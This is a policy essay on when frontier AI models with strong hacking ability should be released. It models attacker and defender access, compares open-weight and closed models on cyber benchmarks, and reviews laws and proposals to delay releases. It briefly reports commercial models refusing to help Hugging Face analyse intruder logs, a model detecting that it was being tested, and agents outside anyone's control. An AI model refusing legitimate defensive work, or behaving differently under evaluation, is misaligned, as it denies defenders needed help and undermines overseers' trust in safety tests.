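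Suppose a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year. Its average wait is 1/λ years, and its chance of having a substitute by time t is

1 − e^(−λt).

If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. In his main example, Commey assumes λ = 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, values chosen for illustration rather than measured. At those rates, 61 percent of such attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute within a year.

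Restriction then gives attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders. In this model, that happens exactly when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. After a year, 39 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders would still lack the capability, so a public release at that point would benefit a larger share of defenders.

Restrictions can hold up defenders, as happened after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Commey, the company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. This is a single case, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long they delay defenders.

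None of this is enough to justify releasing a model. Opportunistic attackers, who would never build or steal a substitute, gain the full capability on release. Suppose each unit of capability lets defenders do as much good as it lets sophisticated attackers do harm. After a year, release adds 0.50 units of good and 0.39 of harm. If opportunists do only a fifth as much harm with the same capability (an invented figure), they add another 0.20, which brings the harm to 0.59 and makes it greater than the good. The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence, and nobody can recall published weights if the estimates are wrong.

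Commey compared four policies: lasting controlled access, a defender-first window followed by open weights, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with hardly any. He tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, the window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access came out best in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones. In the main example, a window of 1.72 years came out best, but he allowed at most two years and warns against reading the length as a recommendation.

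The two papers also treat a developer's interests differently. In the game by Landolt and colleagues, delay costs the developer money, so the developer may end the window too soon. Commey points out that a company selling hosted access earns subscription revenue from keeping the weights private, whether or not this makes anyone safer. A company can have both incentives, so it may release a hosted model too early and still restrict its weights for longer than security requires.

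### The chance of a real head start

Early access protects nobody until defenders have used it. Commey therefore calculates the chance that selected defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ a year and the window lasts τ years, that chance is

μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that the defenders finish first. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

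Suppose defenders take three months on average (μ = 4). If attackers take about 13 months on average to find substitutes (λ = 0.95), a three-month window has about a 57 percent chance of giving defenders a real head start. If attackers take only four months (λ = 3), the chance falls to 47 percent. The table also covers slower and faster defenders and longer windows.

| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | 3-month window | 6-month window | No time limit |
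|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (μ = 4) | 12.6 months (λ = 0.95) | 57% | 74% | 81% |
| 3 months (μ = 4) | 4 months (λ = 3) | 47% | 55% | 57% |
| 6 weeks (μ = 8) | 4 months (λ = 3) | 68% | 72% | 73% |
| 12 months (μ = 1) | 4 months (λ = 3) | 16% | 22% | 25% |

In the second row, the chance can't exceed 57 percent however long the window is, because attackers find a substitute first in the other 43 percent of cases. Doubling the window to six months raises the chance from 47 to 55 percent, while doubling the defenders' speed instead raises it to 68 percent. Speeding up deployment always helps more than lengthening the window by the same factor, because a longer window also gives attackers more time.

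A developer that has decided to delay a release can therefore gain more by paying for patch testing or lending engineers to overloaded projects than by waiting another three months. Commey suggests ending the delay when certain results are achieved, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of on a set date. This removes the risk of releasing on schedule with nothing fixed, but it could keep a model restricted for years if the selected defenders are slow.

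The formula treats attackers as equally likely to find a substitute on any day of the window, but open-weight models arrive on particular dates. If a substitute were certain to appear exactly four months after the restricted release, no attacker would have one during a three-month window. Defenders with μ = 4 would then succeed 63 percent of the time instead of 47 percent. A four-month window would raise that to 74 percent, and a longer one would add nothing.

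The formula also covers only one typical deployment and does not include the number of people protected. If the makers of the PDF library are not among the selected defenders, the firm with the office agent gets no head start, regardless of what the formula gives for the defenders who were selected.

### How soon substitutes appear

The best public evidence on substitutes is the lag between closed models and open-weight ones of similar ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts it at four to eight months for AI in general, based on other organisations' data. In July 2026, AISI published its own figures for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the closed Opus 4.6 from four months earlier, and the open-weight DeepSeek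 V4-Pro did about as well as the closed Opus 4.5 from five months earlier. On the 32-step simulated attack "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

The overall lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. AISI cautions that these results do not predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

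A first indication came from a test of Kimi K3, a larger Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, published its weights on 27 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written jointly by UK AISI and CAISI, an American government testing centre, found it well below the newest leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser.

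| Test | Leading US models, safeguards off | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench, flaws fully exploited | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
| "The Last Ones", average steps out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Less than four months after Mythos Preview first finished "The Last Ones", Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which finished it in one of ten attempts. The lag on exploits was longer, but its length was still unknown because no open model had fully exploited any of the 41 flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set.

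The Decoder offers a possible explanation. A US official has alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers. If so, Moonshot would have received few answers about advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block them. The filters would then slow imitators as well as customers. This explanation fits the scores, but it is a conjecture, because the test did not examine how Moonshot trained the model.

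If attackers waited four to seven months on average, as the lag suggests, λ would be 3 to 1.7. With μ = 4 and a three-month window, defenders would have a 47 to 53 percent chance of a head start. But Commey warns that the gap between release dates is not the time an attacker needs. A spy who steals the weights does not have to wait for an open model. A small gang may have to wait longer, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3.

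Attackers can also use another company's hosted model. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish "The Last Ones", also in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that recent gains were not limited to one family of models. For attackers who can get past OpenAI's filters, withholding Mythos Preview may have delayed access to similar capabilities by only weeks.

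### Do other models already match Mythos Preview?

Some critics deny that Mythos Preview was ever ahead. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the belief that it was better at finding flaws is "just not true". He gives no data, and a reader objected in a comment on the post that nobody could be so sure without the details Anthropic had withheld.

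The security company AISLE tested the claim by giving other models the pieces of code that contained flaws Anthropic had publicised, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. All eight models found the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, including a small open-weight model that costs 11 cents per million tokens. None found the trick that Mythos Preview had used to fit its attack into the available space, though AISLE says they suggested other workable methods. Results were mixed for a flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. One open model reconstructed the whole attack, and another called the code safe. A second company, Vidoc Security, found that Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 in none.

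AISLE's test left out much of the work of finding flaws, because it showed the models where to look. As an invented example, suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them contains a flaw, and a model wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The model looks perfect if it is shown only the flawed function. If it searches the whole program, it produces about 500 false alarms along with the one real finding, and somebody has to check them all. AISLE also sells its own AI-assisted search for flaws, so it benefits if people think the choice of model matters little.

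The security company Semgrep tested whether models could find only one common kind of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may open a particular record. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms. The best Claude model, Opus 4.6, scored 37 percent and cost about eight times as much per flaw found. A comparison with Opus 4.6 does not show that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos Preview. Drew Dennison, Semgrep's co-founder, thinks that Mythos Preview's real strength is turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that".

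Other tests also suggest that Mythos Preview has a real lead over earlier models. XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking it, had ten experts try the model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the model missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when it could read the source code.

These results are compatible. Cheap public models can recognise many flaws in code they are given. On the evidence up to July, open-weight models were far behind at building exploits, although hosted competitors had caught up. SC Media reports that GPT-5.6 beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

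Whether a substitute is adequate therefore depends on what someone wants to do. The maintainer of the PDF library mostly needs to find and fix flaws, and a public model can help her with that. An attacker who wants a new exploit gains more from the abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict. This is a reason to restrict exploit-building for as long as open models lag behind and the filters on hosted models work. It is a weaker reason to withhold a whole model, which would also withhold the abilities that defenders need most.

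### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a decision about release would need and that nobody has measured. The second column gives the nearest available evidence.

| Unmeasured quantity | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| How long sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route | The open-weight lag, which covers one route |
| How long different defenders need, and what it costs them to obtain and legally use one | Target times for reviewing applications to access programmes |
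| How long it takes to get from access to working protection | Anthropic's patch counts, which leave out installation |
| How many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do | Reports of attacks with ARTEX and cheap models |
| How much extra protection wider access produces, and whether capability is cheaper to turn into attack or defence | Advertised prices, which leave out people's work |
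| How often safeguards block legitimate defence, how long an exception takes, and whether secret data can stay in-house | Hugging Face's experience and developers' tests of refusals |

The harm from opportunists is especially hard to estimate. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October 2026 as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But the number of disclosed flaws does not measure how many attackers needed an open model to exploit them.

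The first and third quantities matter most in the head-start formula. The first may stay unknown, because a spy agency that has stolen a model has no reason to announce the theft. Developers could measure the third by asking each partner to record when it received access, when it had a tested patch, and when most of its users had installed it.

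## Who can require a delay

Apart from the export order of June 2026, nearly all the delays described so far were voluntary. A developer that waits bears all the disadvantages of waiting, while everyone shares any gain in safety.

Suppose two rivals each have a new model and consider holding it for three months. If both wait, each loses 1 unit of income and values the added safety at 3. If only one waits, it loses 5 because customers leave, the rival gains 4, and the small gain in safety is worth 1 to each. With these invented numbers, a developer's result depends on both choices:

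| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| Developer releases | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer does better by releasing. Both therefore release and get 0. A rule requiring both to delay would give each of them 2.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter saying that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI research, but did not ask for a slowdown yet. Zvi reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

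Companies sometimes delay a release on their own, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but they can also change their own rules. Anthropic has already dropped its pledge to pause, and *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei calls the company's newest measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. Rivals can't easily agree among themselves to wait, because competition law restricts deals to hold back products. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei acknowledging that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

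### What governments can do now

| Authority | Power over a release | Reaches internal use? | Testing before release? | Penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Mostly not | Yes, by the developer | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
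| California, under SB 53 | None; developers must publish safety plans and reports | Yes, through risk summaries sent to the state | Developer follows its own plan | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | None; similar duties to publish and report | Partly | Developer follows its own plan | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
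| US Commerce Department, under export controls | Can forbid access by foreigners | Yes, for foreign employees | No | Civil and criminal penalties | Used against Anthropic in June 2026 |
| White House accord | None | Yes | Yes, but no set standard | None | Signed in September 2026 |
| Federal testing centre (CAISSI) | None | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | None | Has tested Chinese open-weight models |

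The European Commission has the strongest permanent powers. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and it can fine a developer that refuses to restrict or withdraw one. A company with €30 billion in yearly turnover would risk a fine of up to €900 million. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission will usually act after the release. The AI Act also covers only models on the European market, which leaves out most use of a model for a company's own research.

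California learns more about what happens inside companies but cannot stop any of it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that such paperwork changes much, pointing out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for its own use. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban. Anthropic supported several state transparency laws but argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough.

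The June order against Anthropic is the only clear case of the US government taking a leading model off the market. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) criticise this use of laws written for other purposes. They cite legal scholars who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI both ended within weeks through informal negotiation, so other developers can learn little from them about what would get a model blocked.

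### The White House accord and the federal centre

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks companies to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. Each company should have an internal team that checks these controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives their reports, according to the text in RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). RedState lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as a signatory, while the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists its chief executive, Sam Altman.

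Because the accord covers training, it could catch problems before release that the European rules would miss. But RedState's writer, who spent 30 years in regulated industries, points out that the accord contains no standards. Under this approach, which Trump calls "self-policing", an auditor can check whether a company's controls work as intended, but nobody outside the company has the power to object if those controls were meant to do too little.

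The federal centre that Amodei wants to strengthen is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, the US standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Trump administration decided to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). The current name uses the president's preferred term, "super intelligence".

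NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a centre that makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads evaluations of risks to national security. Approving or blocking releases is not among its tasks. The centre is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a duty that could be awkward if it ever had to regulate the same technology at home. It concentrates on demonstrable risks such as hacking and chemical weapons, and its list does not mention loss of control over a model, which was the danger at Hugging Face.

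### Amodei's five proposals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives what he calls an "early outline" of a law. In Parekh's summary, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models, and would contain five parts:

| Proposal | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
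| Outside testing | Tests by government or licensed firms, with power to block releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside the company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors have |
| Waiting period | A wait before a much more capable model may help build later ones |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past set levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security |

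This would fill the largest gap in current law by letting an authority stop a model before release and even before the company's own researchers used it. In June, Amodei had already called for mandatory tests covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

The tests in Amodei's plan would have to be written first, since an agency can't fairly block a model for failing a test that doesn't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, sees a similar problem in OpenAI's policy blueprint, which also asks for a stronger federal centre. It objects that the duties OpenAI lists have to be carried out in sequence, and that the blueprint doesn't state their prerequisites.

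Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, but Zvi reports that the evaluators do not get access to everything an employee would, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. A law could specify which secrets evaluators may see and what they must report.

### What a 90-day wait would delay

The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Amodei proposes an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the rule would have narrow exceptions for safety and security work. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days.

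Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary 14-day wait hopelessly weak. He supposes that six more generations of models lead to one that nobody can stop. The voluntary waits would then total 84 days. By the same reasoning, the proposed legal waits would total 360 to 540 days.

Even that is too generous, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days sets the work back by

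w × (1 − 1/s).

If a new model doubles the speed of research, waiting 90 days to use it sets the company back 45 days, and six such waits set it back about nine months. The setback grows as models become better at research. A 90-day wait would set the company back 81 days if the model made the work ten times as fast, but hardly at all if the model barely helped.

Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on safety. On these assumptions, the initial waiting period would be shorter than that, which may be why he wants an agency to be able to extend it. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first.

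### Training pauses or limits on computing power

A law could slow development by limiting how much computing power companies devote to making models more capable. Or it could let them train as fast as they like until a model reaches a set level of ability, then stop them if their safeguards are not good enough. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. A company stopped under that rule can resume as soon as its safeguards are adequate, so it has a commercial reason to work on them, whereas a computing limit slows careful and careless companies equally.

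A computing limit is easier to check than a safeguard requirement, because inspectors can count processors but have to judge whether safeguards are adequate. That judgement depends on tests, which models increasingly recognise. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. She also says that testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and that the company released it anyway. A pause rule would have to state whether a developer may proceed after an inconclusive test.

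OpenAI made a rival proposal within hours of Amodei's essay. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI may surpass people and raise the limits as safety methods improve. According to UA.News, a company would have to show that it can handle the risks of one level before moving to the next. OpenAI would track ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate it differently. The proposal resembles Amodei's pause rule but omits the government's role and the consequences for companies that break the rules.

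### The case against

Opponents doubt that the danger justifies government-required delays. Trump has called the fear that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", and CBS News reports that Sacks, his former AI adviser, wants companies to manage safety risks themselves. The companies know their systems best, and a government can delay the wrong model. The June order kept defenders from using Mythos 5 for about two weeks. A permanent licensing system could delay every new model, including those that turn out to be harmless.

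Leaving the decision to companies works better if they pay for the damage they cause. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law, under which a company is liable if it fails to take reasonable care, and a company that complied with a new AI law could still be liable under his proposal. But liability alone is a weak deterrent against very large disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. It also works slowly when the victim does not at first know whose agents broke in, as happened at Hugging Face.

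Other critics fear that the leading firms will write the rules to suit themselves. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that the company's leaders sincerely believe what they say. But even a sincere company can propose rules that happen to hurt its rivals. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic was promoting leaked in October 2026, and that an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state law. Amodei now says that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

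Limiting the law to frontier companies spares small ones the cost of audits. A challenger would face that cost only when it reached the frontier, just as it started to threaten the leaders. Open-weight developers might have a bigger problem. If the law requires working safeguards on any released model above a certain level, publishing such a model's weights could become illegal in practice, because users can remove the safeguards.

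Huang's objection is strongest here. *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes his testimony to Congress that the freedom to build with AI should not be "limited to a handful of companies". The concern is reasonable, even though Nvidia profits when many companies build models. Huang also accepts that both open and closed models need "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", so he and Amodei disagree more about who may stop a release than about testing.

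In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose measures that would be useful even if the danger proves small. They are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They want the government to prepare by learning more about automated AI research, without putting careful developers at a disadvantage or concentrating power in a few firms. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could act faster than Congress, but its members would be policing themselves.

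### Would China catch up?

Huang told Congress that America "must win the global AI competition", and Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown with a similar argument. The strength of that argument depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the American lead at six to seven months. It cites IFP's estimate that American developers' roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power should put them 13 months ahead, but that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models.

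If that is right, delaying public release need not shrink the lead. Keeping models secret for six more months would also deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new material to distil. But this kind of delay doesn't slow development inside American companies.

Limits on computing power would shorten the lead more, but less than proportionally. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. Halving American computing power would then cut the 13-month advantage to just under ten. Six 90-day waits would be a bigger problem, because they might set American developers back nine months, which is more than the current lead. China would then move ahead if its developers kept their pace, but not if they slowed down for lack of American models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects them to slow considerably, though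 the estimates it relies on vary widely.

Amodei wants to protect America's lead with tighter controls on chip exports while seeking a safety agreement with China. Beijing may not welcome that combination. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's September plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

### After the November elections

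Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The Associated Press expects them to try to regulate AI, perhaps with help from some Republicans. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Zvi reports that Amodei also backs three existing bills, but those cover exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and would not delay a release.

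Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI says in a Bulgarian news report on the Democrats' plans that, in recent months, many more members of Congress have become interested in banning recursive self-improvement. The report also describes an expert panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, which has proposed standards for safety tests, independent oversight and mandatory incident reports. California could adopt such rules without Congress, unless a federal law barred states from doing so.
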